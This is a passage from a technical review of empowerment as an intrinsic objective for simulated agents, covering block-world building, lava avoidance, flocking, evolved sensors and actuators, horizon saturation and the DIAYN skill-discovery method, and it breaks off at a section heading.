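The climbing agent's empowerment rose until about turn 700, when the agent settled at the top of its staircase. In the finished world, the other two bodies would have had less empowerment than the climber. Their scores jumped up and down during the building because the climber was not building to raise them. For a while between turns 500 and 600, the world it had built also happened to suit a flyer.

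The flying agent's empowerment rose quickly as it cleared the blocks away, but the cleared world suited the other two bodies poorly. The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment in their own world than the other would have had there, so neither body is better in both worlds. The non-climber had less empowerment than the other two even in the world it had kept for itself. But those two would have had less in that world than in the ones they shaped for themselves.

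These comparisons come from single runs chosen as typical, so they don't show how often a world happens to suit the wrong body. They do support a distinction that Salge and colleagues wanted to make between improving one's own position and changing the environment. An agent that walks to a good position in a maze benefits only itself, while a staircase built by one agent can be used immediately by a newcomer with a similar body.

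### New actions and stronger actions

The pendulum and block world experiments change the actuators in different ways. The pendulum's agent can always push in either direction, and the experiment varies how strong the pushes can be. In the block world, the flying agent has two actions that the other agents don't, moving up and moving down.

Raising the budget makes the pendulum's actuator stronger, which increases empowerment in every state. The preferred states change only because some states gain more than others. A new ability, however, can change which states are connected. An agent that can't climb is trapped at the bottom of a deep pit no matter how fast it walks, while one that can fly has the pit as extra space to move in.

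The bodies also differ in more than the actions available to them. The climbing and non-climbing agents have the same 12 commands, but walking into a block has a different effect for each. The flyer has two more commands and is also not subject to gravity. A designer who specified only the actuator variables would therefore miss the difference between an agent that builds staircases and one that stands still. Takahashi and Hayashi allow for this by treating empowerment as a property of the whole interface between a body and its environment, not of the controller that chooses the actions.

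### Scoring by location

Salge and colleagues always scored the block-world agents on their final location. The agents could observe the whole world when choosing an action, but two outcomes counted as different only if the agent ended up in a different place. The researchers call this a simplification and acknowledge that it focuses the agent on mobility and on structures that improve mobility.

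The staircases and the cleared shafts depend on this choice of sensors as much as on the agents' bodies. If the score also distinguished different arrangements of blocks, the flying agent would have a reason to keep some blocks. It could put each one in many places, much like the pushable box on the grid, and destroying a block would permanently remove those outcomes. Salge and colleagues suggest a smaller change, adding sensors for the blocks directly around the agent, and expect that it could encourage a wider variety of structures.

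*Scaling Empowered Agents* later used a different score in a similar but much larger world. It trained an agent in a version of Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, and defined empowerment over the agent's inventory alone. The researchers left out health, hunger and thirst because rewarding control over those levels would also reward the ability to make the agent's own health worse. Their agent gathered wood and saplings and made tools, and early in training it built a simple house out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared. In both studies, the agent acquired the kind of options its score counted, which were places to go in the earlier study and things to carry in this one, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the score.

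### Lava, and why a dead agent has no empowerment

Salge and colleagues next used the climbing agent to test how empowerment-driven agents respond to danger. They added lava, which kills any agent in an adjacent block. A dead agent's move commands have no effect.

In the first lava experiment, a stream of lava divided a world of 5 × 6 × 5 blocks, and the agent started on the smaller side. It usually picked up a block of earth near the stream, placed it above the lava and crossed to the larger side. In the illustrated example, the agent finished the bridge within 50 turns. It also usually avoided removing blocks that held the lava back.

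The agent chose each action only to maximize its options over the following 15 steps, with no plan to build a bridge. Holding a block gave it more options than not holding one, and once it stood near the stream, placing the block gave it even more. After it crossed, its behaviour varied more from run to run, probably because no later project offered as large a gain in options.

In a separate experiment, the lava spread every five turns from a source in one corner of an 8 × 3 × 7 block world, and the agent started in another corner. At first the lava made little difference, and the agent moved to the middle, where it could reach about 55 to 65 locations. Around turn 10, the lava began to cut off some of these locations. The agent most often responded by putting down a block and standing on it as a small island. The next most common response was to dig a hole, cover it and tunnel underground.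 In other runs, the agent stopped the lava with a combination of dams and trenches. All runs started from the same position, so the differences came from the random sampling.

No agent died in about 50 observed runs of this spreading-lava experiment, even though the agents had no explicit penalty for dying. The empowerment formula itself penalizes death, because a dead agent stays in the same place whatever it attempts, which leaves it with one possible outcome and zero bits of empowerment. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that this is true of terminal states in general. Changing the sensors doesn't help a dead agent, because its actions can't affect any sensor's readings, so the objective rewards survival under many choices of sensors and actuators.

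Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement learner with a large penalty for touching lava would also avoid it. But that penalty alone would give the learner no reason to dig tunnels or build bridges between islands, whereas the empowerment-seeking agent did both to recover its mobility. They add that a real animal would more likely avoid lava because of the pain than because it thought about its future options.

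The protection depends on what the agent knows and how far it looks ahead. These agents had a perfect model of how lava spreads, and a danger more than 15 steps away had no effect on their scores. Their world was also deterministic, so they never had to gamble. An agent that maximises expected empowerment may risk death for a large enough gain, because death only reduces its empowerment to zero. If it could stay where it has 16 reachable locations, or 4 bits, it would accept an even chance of death when survival offered more than 8 bits, or 256 locations.

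## Groups of agents: sensing neighbours or sensing one's own heading

The agents in the box world and the block world were alone in their environments. When many agents share a space, each is part of the others' environment, and the choice of sensor variables can determine whether the presence of other agents increases or reduces an agent's control. In three simulations of crowds, every agent tried to keep its own options open. One crowd became an aligned flock, one formed dense clusters, and one split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

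### Neighbours as something to look at

Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulated discs moving on an endless plane. Each disc has a ring of 40 light sensors, each covering 9 degrees. A sensor reads 1 if other discs fill more than half of its field of view and 0 otherwise, so an agent's whole view is a string of 40 ones and zeros. At each step, the agent can move straight ahead at one of three speeds (8, 10 or 12 disc radii per step) or turn 15 degrees left or right at the middle speed.

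The agent looks four steps ahead. For each of its five moves, it works out every position it could reach afterwards, assuming the other discs keep moving in straight lines. It then counts the different views it would have from those positions and makes the move with the highest count. Each move can lead to at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 positions, which caps the count. This is close to empowerment. The agent's forecast is deterministic, so the logarithm of the count is the capacity of the channel from its later moves to its view, provided the agent may stop and look at any step.

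Groups of 50 agents stayed together and faced the same way, although the rule specifies neither behaviour. Physicists measure alignment with an order parameter, the length of the average of all the agents' heading arrows. It equals 1 when all the agents face the same way and falls to about 0 when their headings cancel out. The flock reached about 0.98, within 1% of a typical value for starlings. Collisions were also 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control, because a predicted collision ends that branch of the forecast and removes all the views beyond it.

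An agent alone on the plane sees 40 zeros wherever it goes, so it has only one possible view and its empowerment is zero bits. Neighbours can raise its empowerment because they are the only things it can see. They also have to be close, since a single disc more than about 25 radii away can't fill half a sensor and so isn't detected. Charlesworth and Turner explain the cohesion by noting that nearby agents have the most freedom to rearrange their relative positions.

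The agents' speeds may explain why they also align. Two discs travelling in opposite directions separate by 20 radii per step and soon lose sight of each other. Discs travelling side by side stay in view, and each small turn or change of speed alters what they see. An orderly flock can therefore score highly, because the score depends on the variety of the agents' possible futures, not on how varied the flock is now.

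The result depends on the sensor's resolution and on the actuators. *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Devereux and Turner, 2023) used the same kind of visual sensor but replaced the count of views with their entropy. Cohesive groups formed with roughly 10 to 100 sensors. With too few, different positions look the same, and with too many, nearly every view is unique, so all moves score the same. Although all agents scored the same kind of view, fast agents with moderate turns formed an aligned flock, while other speeds and turning angles produced disordered groups or rotating clusters.

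### Neighbours as a number

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, gave each agent a much simpler sensor, which reports only how many agents are in the 7 × 7 square of tiles around it. They placed 1,000 agents on a 100 × 100 grid with wrap-around edges and used a horizon of one step. An agent moves one tile at a time and can't enter an occupied tile.

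The agents first moved at random while the researchers recorded which moves led to which readings. From these records, the researchers calculated the empowerment of each reading, and the agents moved towards the readings with the highest values. The researchers updated the values after every million moves. In the illustrated runs, the agents gathered into dense clusters surrounded by rings, and later into a large block with a membrane-like border. These structures were temporary because the new arrangement changed the statistics and therefore the rule for moving.

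An agent has the most control when its surroundings are neither empty nor full, because its sensor reads zero in an empty region whatever it does, and it can't move when it is boxed in. In a separate experiment with randomly moving agents, Capdepuy and colleagues confirmed that empowerment peaked at an intermediate level of crowding. For agents that knew their current sensor reading, the level of crowding that maximised empowerment differed among the three sensors tested.

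### Other agents as interference

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin let each agent score part of its own future state. Other agents matter only because they disturb that state. For agent *n*, the scored reading is approximately

Yₙ = CₙFₙₙUₙ + Σ CₙFₙₘUₘ + Zₙ,

where the sum runs over every other agent *m*. Uₙ is the agent's own sequence of actions, and Fₙₙ describes how strongly those actions change its later state. Fₙₘ describes how strongly another agent's actions change it, and Zₙ is sensor noise. The sensor matrix Cₙ picks the components that count. If the state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, for example, the matrix (0 0 1) keeps the heading and drops the rest. The F matrices come from a linear approximation around what would happen if nobody acted.

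The first term is the agent's signal. The sum is interference, because what the others might do makes the agent's own effect harder to detect. When only one number counts, empowerment is

E = ½ log₂ (1 + S/(N + I)),

where S is the strength of the agent's signal when it uses its power budget as well as possible, N is the sensor noise and I is the interference.

The interference an agent faces depends on how the others distribute their power, which may in turn depend on the interference they face. Shah and colleagues therefore have each agent in turn find its best distribution by water-filling, with the others' held fixed, and repeat the cycle until no distribution changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing its distribution alone. In the experiments below, each agent scores a single angle, so its best distribution is the same whatever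 the others do, and the procedure converges in one round. With several scored components, the agents' choices can depend on each other.

To act, each agent follows the gradient of its own empowerment, on the assumption that the others do nothing during that step.

### Two linked pendulums

The smallest group had two agents. Each drove the hinge of its own pendulum, and an elastic tendon joined the pendulums' tips. The scored outcome was each agent's own angle 1.3 seconds later.

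Shah and colleagues varied how much torque each motor could apply. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the two had similar strength, both could reach the top together, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. No agent with a torque limit below about 0.5 (in the simulation's units) got upright by pursuing its own empowerment.

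Dominance and cooperation therefore came from the same objective and sensor. In the formula, a stronger partner adds more interference to the weaker agent's channel, but the tendon also lets one agent physically lift or restrain the other.

### Why a shared heading costs control

The large group was a flock of 125 agents, based on Vicsek and colleagues' standard flocking model. Every agent moves at constant speed in a space with wrap-around edges, and a built-in rule turns its heading towards its neighbours' headings. Shah and colleagues added one control, which lets an agent accelerate its own turning, and scored each agent on its heading alone.

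Without the added control, the flock quickly aligned. The order parameter approached 1, and average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher and the order parameter stayed near 0, but the agents were still organised. They started with random headings, passed through thin, thread-like formations, and settled into two streams moving in opposite directions. The order parameter is near 0 for both this arrangement and disorder, because two equal and opposite streams cancel, as random headings do.

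A simplified version of the alignment rule shows how aligning with neighbours reduces an agent's control. Suppose the pull on an agent is proportional to the sine of the angle between its heading and its neighbours'. If an agent aligned with its neighbours turns slightly away, it drifts back like a hanging pendulum, so little of the turn remains to be sensed later. If it faces exactly the opposite way, there is no net pull, and a slight turn to either side grows, as it does for a pendulum balanced upright.

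Suppose a lone agent's turn keeps its size over the horizon, and its signal and noise are equal, which gives 0.5 bits of empowerment. If agreeing neighbours shrink the turn to 37% of its size, opposing neighbours would enlarge it to 272%. Ignoring interference, the agent has 0.09 bits when its neighbours agree and 1.53 bits when they oppose it.

This explanation applies most easily to agents where the streams meet. Agents deep inside a stream have neighbours that mostly agree with them, and an average over the whole flock doesn't show how much control they keep.

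### Acting for another agent's control

Shah and colleagues also tested altruistic agents, which choose the actions that maximise a specified partner's empowerment. In the linked pendulums, the left agent still maximised its own empowerment, while the right agent maximised the left agent's. The left pendulum reached the top across a much wider range of torques, including some at which it was too weak to get there without help. Giving the right agent more torque widened the range further.

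In a flock of 100, one agent was the leader, and all 100 acted to increase the leader's empowerment, which rose. The leader moved in the opposite direction to the others, which aligned with each other and gave up much of their own directional freedom. This fits the pendulum comparison, since the others amplify the leader's turns most when they all face the opposite way.

An agent that maximises only its own empowerment may have no reason to help another. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, gives the example of a well that an agent can escape only if another agent pulls it out. The agent outside can either help or leave its partner there, which gives it one bit of empowerment. After a rescue it can either stay out or climb in, which is also one bit, so rescuing its partner doesn't increase its empowerment.

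### How much of the difference comes from the sensor

Shah and colleagues contrast their two streams with Charlesworth and Turner's single flock and conclude that the choice of sensors matters. The mechanisms support this conclusion, but the two studies also differ in their dynamics, actions and ways of measuring options. Charlesworth and Turner's agents can change speed and have no alignment rule, while Shah and colleagues' agents move at a fixed speed and follow a rule that constantly aligns them with their neighbours.

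The two streams need the alignment rule as well as the heading sensor. Without the rule, an agent scored on its heading on Charlesworth and Turner's plane could reach nine headings in four steps, from 60 degrees left to 60 degrees right, wherever its neighbours were. Its empowerment would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, everywhere, so it would have no reason to respond to other agents except to avoid predicted collisions.

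Turley and Turner (2026), in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, offer some evidence that the alignment rule would not also split a flock of agents whose objective scores what they see. They combined the visual objective with a conventional tendency to align with neighbours, and the flock stayed together best at an intermediate strength of alignment. This result may not apply to the alignment rule in the Vicsek flock, which acts on the agents whatever they choose, because Turley and Turner's agents weighed alignment against the variety of their future views when choosing a move.

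The starting conditions also differ. Shah and colleagues began with random headings. Charlesworth and Turner found that their agents broke up into smaller cohesive groups if they started too scattered or too disordered, because none of them could foresee a single flock within four steps. A visual flock started from random headings might therefore also have a low order parameter, though for a different reason.

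Scoring an agent's own movement doesn't always produce streams either. In *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017) simulated agents that maximise the variety of their own future paths and treat other agents as obstacles. The agents had no alignment rule and no fixed speed. As they looked further ahead, they formed short chains, then a labyrinth, then a pattern of cells.

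### An experiment that would isolate the sensor

A controlled test would keep the dynamics, actions, horizon, power budget and starting states the same, and change only the scored outcome. Running it with and without the alignment rule would give four conditions:

| Scored outcome | No alignment rule | Alignment rule |
|---|---|---|
| View of neighbours | One aligned flock in Charlesworth and Turner | Apparently untested |
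| Own heading | Flat landscape, by the calculation above | Two opposing streams in Shah and colleagues |

Researchers would need to repeat both experiments with the same set of actions and the same measure of options. The noise would also have to be comparable, or an effect of resolution could be mistaken for an effect of sensor type. Researchers would have to measure clustering too, because the order parameter can't distinguish two streams from many small groups.

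In the 2026 model, each agent's matrix C selects only from that agent's own state, so swapping C is not enough to score neighbours. The matrix would have to select from the joint state of the flock. The linear approximation would also fail with sensors that read only 0 or 1, because a tiny movement usually changes none of them. A smooth measure, such as the distances to the nearest few agents, would avoid this problem.

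Nobody appears to have published this test for a moving flock, and Shah and colleagues list varying the sensor as future work. The closest experiments are in Capdepuy's thesis. In one, an agent shares a ring of six sites with an immobile neighbour and can step left, step right or stay. Capdepuy kept the world and the actions the same and changed the sensor. With a sensor for its own position, and that sensor's current reading as context, the agent's one-step empowerment was highest when there was no neighbour. With a sensor for whether a neighbour is adjacent, the agent had no empowerment when there was no neighbour.

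Counting outcomes for an agent that knows where both of them start shows that the sensor can reverse its preference. The neighbour here occupies one site:

| Where the agent starts | Own position scored | Adjacent neighbour scored |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the neighbour | 2 outcomes (1 bit) | 2 outcomes (1 bit) |
| One empty site away | 3 outcomes (1.58 bits) | 2 outcomes (1 bit) |
| Opposite the neighbour | 3 outcomes (1.58 bits) | 1 outcome (0 bits) |

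An agent scored on its own position would move away from its neighbour, while one scored on adjacency would move towards its neighbour from the far side of the ring. In the maps of the box world, changing the sensor alone caused no such reversal.

Capdepuy also compared sensors in larger groups, by placing 50 agents on a 10 × 10 grid and having a computer search for the arrangement with the highest empowerment. With a sensor that reports which of the four adjacent tiles are occupied, the search found a checkerboard, in which each agent's five actions lead to five different readings, or 2.32 bits of empowerment. With a sensor that reports only the total number of agents nearby, it found parallel lines, with an empowerment of 1 bit. The checkerboard would also have given 1 bit with this second sensor, so the search found lines because they were easier to reach, not because they had higher empowerment.

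In another search, Capdepuy looked for the behaviour rule that gave 1,000 agents the highest empowerment. A short-range sensor produced branching, tree-like structures and an empowerment of 1.20 bits, while a longer-range one produced stripes and 1.38 bits. Both sensors registered neighbours, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of sensing an agent's own heading or position. The search chose one rule to benefit the whole group. When agents with the longer-range sensor each pursued their own empowerment instead, they formed many different structures but reached only 0.53 to 0.60 bits, compared with 0.40 for random movement. An agent that moved to a better spot could box in the agents around it.

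## Letting the objective choose its own sensors and actuators

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the sensors and actuators, and the agents' behaviour depended on that choice. Researchers can instead let the objective choose, by keeping whichever sensors and actuators give the agent the most empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues suggested this in the founding paper, pointing out that an agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a better place or by changing its sensors and actuators. They tested the second option with simulated evolution.

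Without limits, this rule amounts to keeping every sensor and actuator. An extra sensor never lowers empowerment, because the agent can still tell apart any outcomes it could before. An extra action never lowers it either, because the agent can leave the action unused. To get a more specific answer, researchers have to decide which sensors and actuators are available and how much to penalize each one.

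### Evolving a sensor

The simulated world is an infinite grid with a signal source at its centre, and the signal weakens with the square of the distance. The agent can stay put or step in four directions. Its sensor consists of detectors at fixed positions relative to its body, and reports only which detector picks up the strongest signal. A sensor with 20 detectors has 20 possible readings, so empowerment cannot exceed log₂ 20, or 4.322 bits.

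Klyubin and colleagues allowed at most 20 detectors, all inside a square of 21 × 21 cells centred on the agent. They scored each layout by its four-step empowerment, minus 0.001 bits per detector. In each generation, the program kept the five best layouts and made new ones from them by adding or removing detectors. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, and there were at least ten runs for each starting position.

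| Agent's starting position (source at 0,0) | Empowerment with the best sensor |
|---|---|
| (0,0) | 4.322 bits |
| (10,0) | 4.322 |
| (10,10) | 3.907 |
| (20,0) | 3.248 |
| (20,10) | 2.858 |
| (20,20) | 2.807 |

Near the source, the best detectors formed a cluster covering the source's location, so the agent could tell from the reading roughly where it was. Farther away, they formed an arc, which registered only the direction of the source. When Klyubin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2008, moving the starting position out one cell at a time, clusters were best up to a distance of 11 cells and arcs were best from 12. They compared this sudden switch to a phase transition and stressed that they had not designed it into the model.

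### What the researchers had already decided

Nobody programmed the switch, but the size of the square largely explains where it happens. In four steps the agent can reach 41 cells, so the source can end up in 41 different positions relative to the agent. A detector placed on one of these positions identifies it exactly, but detectors can only be placed inside the square.

From (10,0), 25 of the 41 positions are inside the square, enough for all 20 detectors. From (10,10), only 15 are inside, which gives log₂ 15 = 3.907 bits, the published value. At a distance of 11 cells along the axis, a cluster can cover 16 positions, for 4 bits. At 12 cells it can cover only 9, for 3.17 bits, which is less than the arc gives even at 20 cells. In a larger square, the cluster would still outperform the arc at greater distances, and the agent at (20,20) could also reach 4.322 bits.

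The cap of 20 detectors also matters. With 41 detectors, an agent starting at the source would have log₂ 41, or 5.36, bits of empowerment. The penalty of 0.001 bits per detector would not have prevented this, because the 41st detector adds 0.036 bits. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per detector, evolution would stop at 14 detectors. Klyubin and colleagues call their penalty arbitrary, and the definition of empowerment does not determine what it should be.

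They also scored each layout from a single starting position. An agent that moved around would need one sensor for many positions, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each position.

Comparing two sensors also requires deciding which readings to use. The evolutionary program scored each layout by that layout's own readings. In the box world, if an agent senses only its own position, adding a box sensor would not raise the score computed from its existing readings. If the score includes the new sensor's readings, the agent can gain empowerment by walking up to the box. The existing score therefore gives no reason to add the sensor, so the reason has to come from a rule that compares scores across sensors.

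### Evolving the actuators

In the companion experiment, Klyubin and colleagues fixed the sensor and evolved the actions. The sensor had 16 states and gave a rough bearing to the source. The agent could have up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells horizontally and four vertically.

At the three starting positions nearest the source, the best sets of actions reached 4 bits, the most that a 16-state sensor can register, and four actions were enough to do so. At the three farther positions, the agent could not travel far enough to change its bearing much, so empowerment was only 2.807 bits, and evolution cut the set to two or three actions. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, four actions were enough for 4 bits at all six positions.

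Each rerun of the evolution produced a different set of actions with the same score. The researchers suggested that an agent can arrange its actions freely, while its sensors have to take information in whatever form the environment provides it. They expected the energy demands and mechanical limits of real bodies to narrow the choice of actuators.

The ceiling is another possible explanation, at least near the source. Four different jumps over four steps can take the agent to as many as 35 cells, but the sensor has only 16 possible readings, so many sets of jumps will produce all of them and score equally on empowerment. The evolved sensors showed a similar pattern. At the source, detectors on any 20 of the 41 positions reach the maximum. That gives about 269 billion equally good layouts, and reruns produced different ones. At (10,10), the agent needs detectors on all 15 available positions,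 and reruns produced almost the same layout every time.

A tighter limit on actions makes the choice more specific. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv let an agent consider every sequence of moves but keep only a small number, which they set. The method picks out distinctive sequences. In one test, the agent kept 4 of 4,096 six-step sequences, and each of the four led to a place that no other sequence reached. In another, 64 three-step sequences led to 16 places. An agent that could keep 16 sequences kept one for each place, and an agent limited to 12 dropped the four places easiest to reach.

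*Task-Agnostic Morphology Evolution* (2021) extends the idea to whole bodies, ranking them by the mutual information between their actions and the states they end up in. A classifier estimates this by predicting the action from the final state. The score also accounts for the number of joints, because a body with more possible actions can transmit more information if the results of those actions remain distinguishable.

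### Eyes and a flash in the dark

To illustrate how sensors and actuators adapt to each other, Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent that has eyes but lives in complete darkness. If sensing uses resources, selection for empowerment will remove the eyes, because nothing the agent does affects what they register. If the agent can produce a flash that it can see, selection will keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful in the ordinary sense.

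Because a sensor and an actuator are worthless without each other, the result can depend on the body the agent starts with. Suppose the objective subtracts 0.1 bits for eyes and 0.1 bits for a flash organ, and adds one bit if the animal can choose whether to flash and see the flash. Either organ alone lowers the score, while the two together raise it by 0.8 bits. If evolution changes one organ at a time, an animal that starts with both will keep both, but one that starts with only eyes will lose them before it can evolve a flash organ.

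Ji and colleagues prove that an agent in a continuous world can have any number of distinguishable skills whose results all lie within an arbitrarily small region. These skills are almost interchangeable for any task in which nearby results have similar value, even if the agent's empowerment is high. Ji and colleagues do find a guaranteed minimum benefit in worlds with a finite number of states, but it assumes that future rewards are equally likely to favour any state, so a body selected for empowerment may be well equipped for tasks that never arise.

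Eyes can also be valuable for what they tell an animal about its situation, even if it can't affect what it sees. The sensor experiments left this out because they scored sensors only on the outcomes those sensors registered. In a separate experiment, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to choose the context instead. A Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds. After each tilt, an infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. For part of the time a book stood there, which changed the distances measured after each tilt.

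The researchers used an evolutionary search to look for a two-state memory, updated only from the robot's own actions and readings, that maximized empowerment. When knowing whether the book was there raised empowerment substantially, the search tended to find a memory that achieved nearly all of that gain, so its two states corresponded to the book being present or absent. The researchers gave the search no information about the book, but they had chosen the head joint, the infrared sensor, the number of bins and the number of memory states, and had made the book the only outside influence on the readings.

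### A sensor that records the agent's own actions

If the allowed sensors include a record of the agent's own actions, the agent can score highly without affecting anything else. Salge and colleagues describe such a sensor in their 2013 review. Every sequence of actions leaves a different record, so an agent with five actions and a horizon of five steps has 5⁵, or 3,125, distinguishable outcomes. Its empowerment is log₂ 3,125, or 11.61 bits, wherever it is.

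No sensor can do better. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives the general limit as

E ≤ T log₂ (number of actions),

where T is the number of steps. A complete action record reaches this limit in every state, so adding any other sensor changes nothing. In the box world, the agent would score 11.61 bits beside the box, ten cells away from it, or walled into a single cell, as long as the record kept working. A language model that reads its own output has a similar record.

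The evolution experiment's limit of 20 readings would have allowed this solution. A 20-state record of the agent's moves would give 4.322 bits at every starting position, including (20,20), where the best signal detectors gave 2.807. Evolution didn't find it because the researchers allowed only detectors for the signal. This restriction made the agent's score depend on its relation to something outside it.

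### Saturation and the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods"

An agent that senses only the world can also reach a point where every state has the same score. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment in a 10 × 10 maze for an agent that senses its own position:

| Horizon | Cells within reach | Empowerment | Gap between best and worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 to 5 | 1.00 to 2.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
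| 2 steps | 3 to 13 | 1.58 to 3.70 | 2.12 |
| 5 steps | 11 to 46 | 3.46 to 5.52 | 2.06 |
| 10 steps | about 23 to 85 | 4.50 to 6.41 | 1.91 |
| Long enough to reach every cell | 100 | 6.64 | 0 |

Lengthening the horizon at first widens the gap between cells' scores, because an agent in an open area gains more options than one in a dead end. The gap later shrinks as an agent starting from the best-placed cells runs out of new places to reach. Eventually every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

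The landscapes in the maze and with the action record are both flat because every state reaches the upper limit on empowerment, so the objective doesn't reward any state more than another. That limit is the logarithm of the number of possible action sequences or of possible readings, whichever is smaller. The number of readings sets the limit in the maze, and the number of action sequences sets it for the agent with an action record.

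Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Gods who know everything and can do anything find no structure in the world to guide them, so they have to act through more limited beings, as the Greek gods did through the human fighters in the Trojan War. The researchers conclude that meaningful behaviour requires limits on sensing and acting, but they leave open how to choose them.

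### An agent that can still gain or lose control

The argument compares states for an agent whose sensors, actuators and horizon are fixed, and it applies only when every state is already at the limit. With a horizon of ten steps, the agent in the maze still prefers a cell from which it can reach 85 others to one from which it can reach 23.

The limit can also rise. Suppose the maze agent gains a switch that it can set to either of two positions from anywhere, and a sensor that reports the setting. It then has 200 outcomes instead of 100, and its empowerment rises from 6.64 to 7.64 bits. Gaining control of something new and independent, like this switch, adds the same amount however much empowerment the agent already has. Extending something it already controls adds less each time, and a hundred-and-first cell would add only 0.014 bits.

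A long horizon can remove the reason to acquire such things promptly. If an agent without the switch could fetch it from any cell and still have time to set it and go anywhere, its score already includes everything the switch would allow, so it is indifferent between fetching the switch now and later. The Greek Gods argument therefore covers an agent that has acquired everything within reach and one that could do so within its horizon from any state, but not one that might lose the opportunity.

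It also doesn't make an agent indifferent to losing the options it has. If the maze also contains a pit that the agent can enter but never leave, the agent can reach 101 places from every ordinary cell, counting the pit, so its empowerment there is 6.66 bits. In the pit, only one outcome is possible, so its empowerment is zero. The agent has no preference among the ordinary cells, but it will avoid the pit. Empowerment can be the same everywhere only if no state permanently removes options.

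### How costs, noise and the horizon restore preferences

Real agents have limited energy, which can keep the landscape from going flat. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* defines "feasible empowerment", which counts only the action sequences that fit within the agent's starting budget. Suppose the agent in the maze has a 100-step horizon but only enough energy for ten moves, and staying put uses no energy. It can reach the same cells as an agent with a ten-step horizon, so its empowerment varies across the maze as it does in the ten-step map. A place to recharge would also stand out, because it would bring more cells within reach.

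Noise can have a similar effect. Anthony and colleagues gave each action a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one and again let the agent keep four sequences. The chosen sequences could end in neighbouring cells when there was no noise, but noise moved the end points farther apart, because an agent aiming for one place could otherwise drift into another. Several of the chosen sequences also included a push against a wall on the way through a doorway.

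A limit restores preferences between states only if it affects some states more than others. An action record that lost the first of the five moves would lower empowerment from 11.61 to 9.29 bits in every state, so no state would be preferred. Empowerment would also stay equal across states if every command used the same amount of energy in every state and the agent's energy budget never varied.

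Ji and colleagues use a gradual horizon instead of a fixed one. The process has some chance of stopping at each step, and the outcome is the agent's state when it stops, so places the agent can reach quickly count for more. They tested this in two rooms joined by a narrow door. Empowerment was highest in the middle of each room when the process ran for about 2 steps on average, and at the door when it ran for about 20. In another small world, where a key gave access to extra areas, the agent fetched the key first and then went to the centre. Having the key gave higher empowerment than being able to fetch it, so the agent had no reason to delay. But if the average time before stopping is very long compared with the time needed to cross the world, the starting point hardly matters, and empowerment again becomes nearly the same everywhere.

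For physical machines, Takahashi and Hayashi propose calculating the maximum empowerment available at each level of average energy use. A designer could use the resulting curve to decide whether an extra actuator adds enough empowerment to justify the energy it uses. This replaces an arbitrary penalty with a measurement in joules, but somebody still has to decide which energy to count. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend including the energy for computing and sensing as well as for movement. They also warn against counting only the energy used beyond what the machine uses when doing nothing, unless that baseline is reported. Otherwise waiting appears to use no energy, and a machine could seem to have control without using any when the environment was changing on its own.

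## Trained agents: where skill learning and language models hide the choice

In a grid world or a small block world, researchers can list or sample an agent's action sequences and count the results. That doesn't work for a simulated robot with dozens of joints or an agent that acts by writing text, so researchers train a neural network to estimate how much the outcome reveals about the agent's behaviour. The sensor variables are then whatever that network receives as input, and a paper may mention them only in a line of its experimental details.

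### A label goes in and a state comes out

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize reward. Skill discovery trains an agent without a task reward. The agent learns a set of skills, which are policies that share one neural network. The skills differ only in a label, Z, which the network receives along with the agent's observations. The program draws a label at random, and the agent follows the matching skill for a fixed time or until the episode ends.

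This arrangement is a channel. The label is the input, the states that the agent visits are the output, and the mutual information between them is

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called DIAYN, which later papers often use as a baseline. Eysenbach and colleagues noted that DIAYN can be read as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills.

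H(Z) is easy to calculate because the program draws the labels with equal probability. H(Z | S) depends on how likely each label is given a state, which nobody knows. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the discriminator, to guess the label from the state. If q(z | s) is the probability that it gives to the correct label, then

I(Z; S) ≥ H(Z) + average of log₂ q(z | s).

Belikov derives the same kind of bound for single actions. The gap between the two sides of the bound measures how far the network's estimated probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it shrinks as the network improves.

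At each step, the agent's reward is log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z), where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator assigns to the agent's skill label z in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With 50 equally likely skills, the reward is log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, when the discriminator assigns the right label a probability of 1. It is 4.64 bits at a probability of one half, and zero at 1/50, which is chance. The agent learns to visit states from which the discriminator can identify its label. The p(z) term is the same in every state, but Eysenbach and colleagues kept it because the agent would otherwise receive only negative rewards and do best by ending the episode quickly.

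An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), learned the input probabilities that maximise the objective, whereas DIAYN fixes them. In a test on a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, VIC soon sampled only a handful of skills, because it favoured those that were already diverse and the others got no practice. DIAYN practised more skills because its probabilities were fixed.

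### Which outcome identifies the skill

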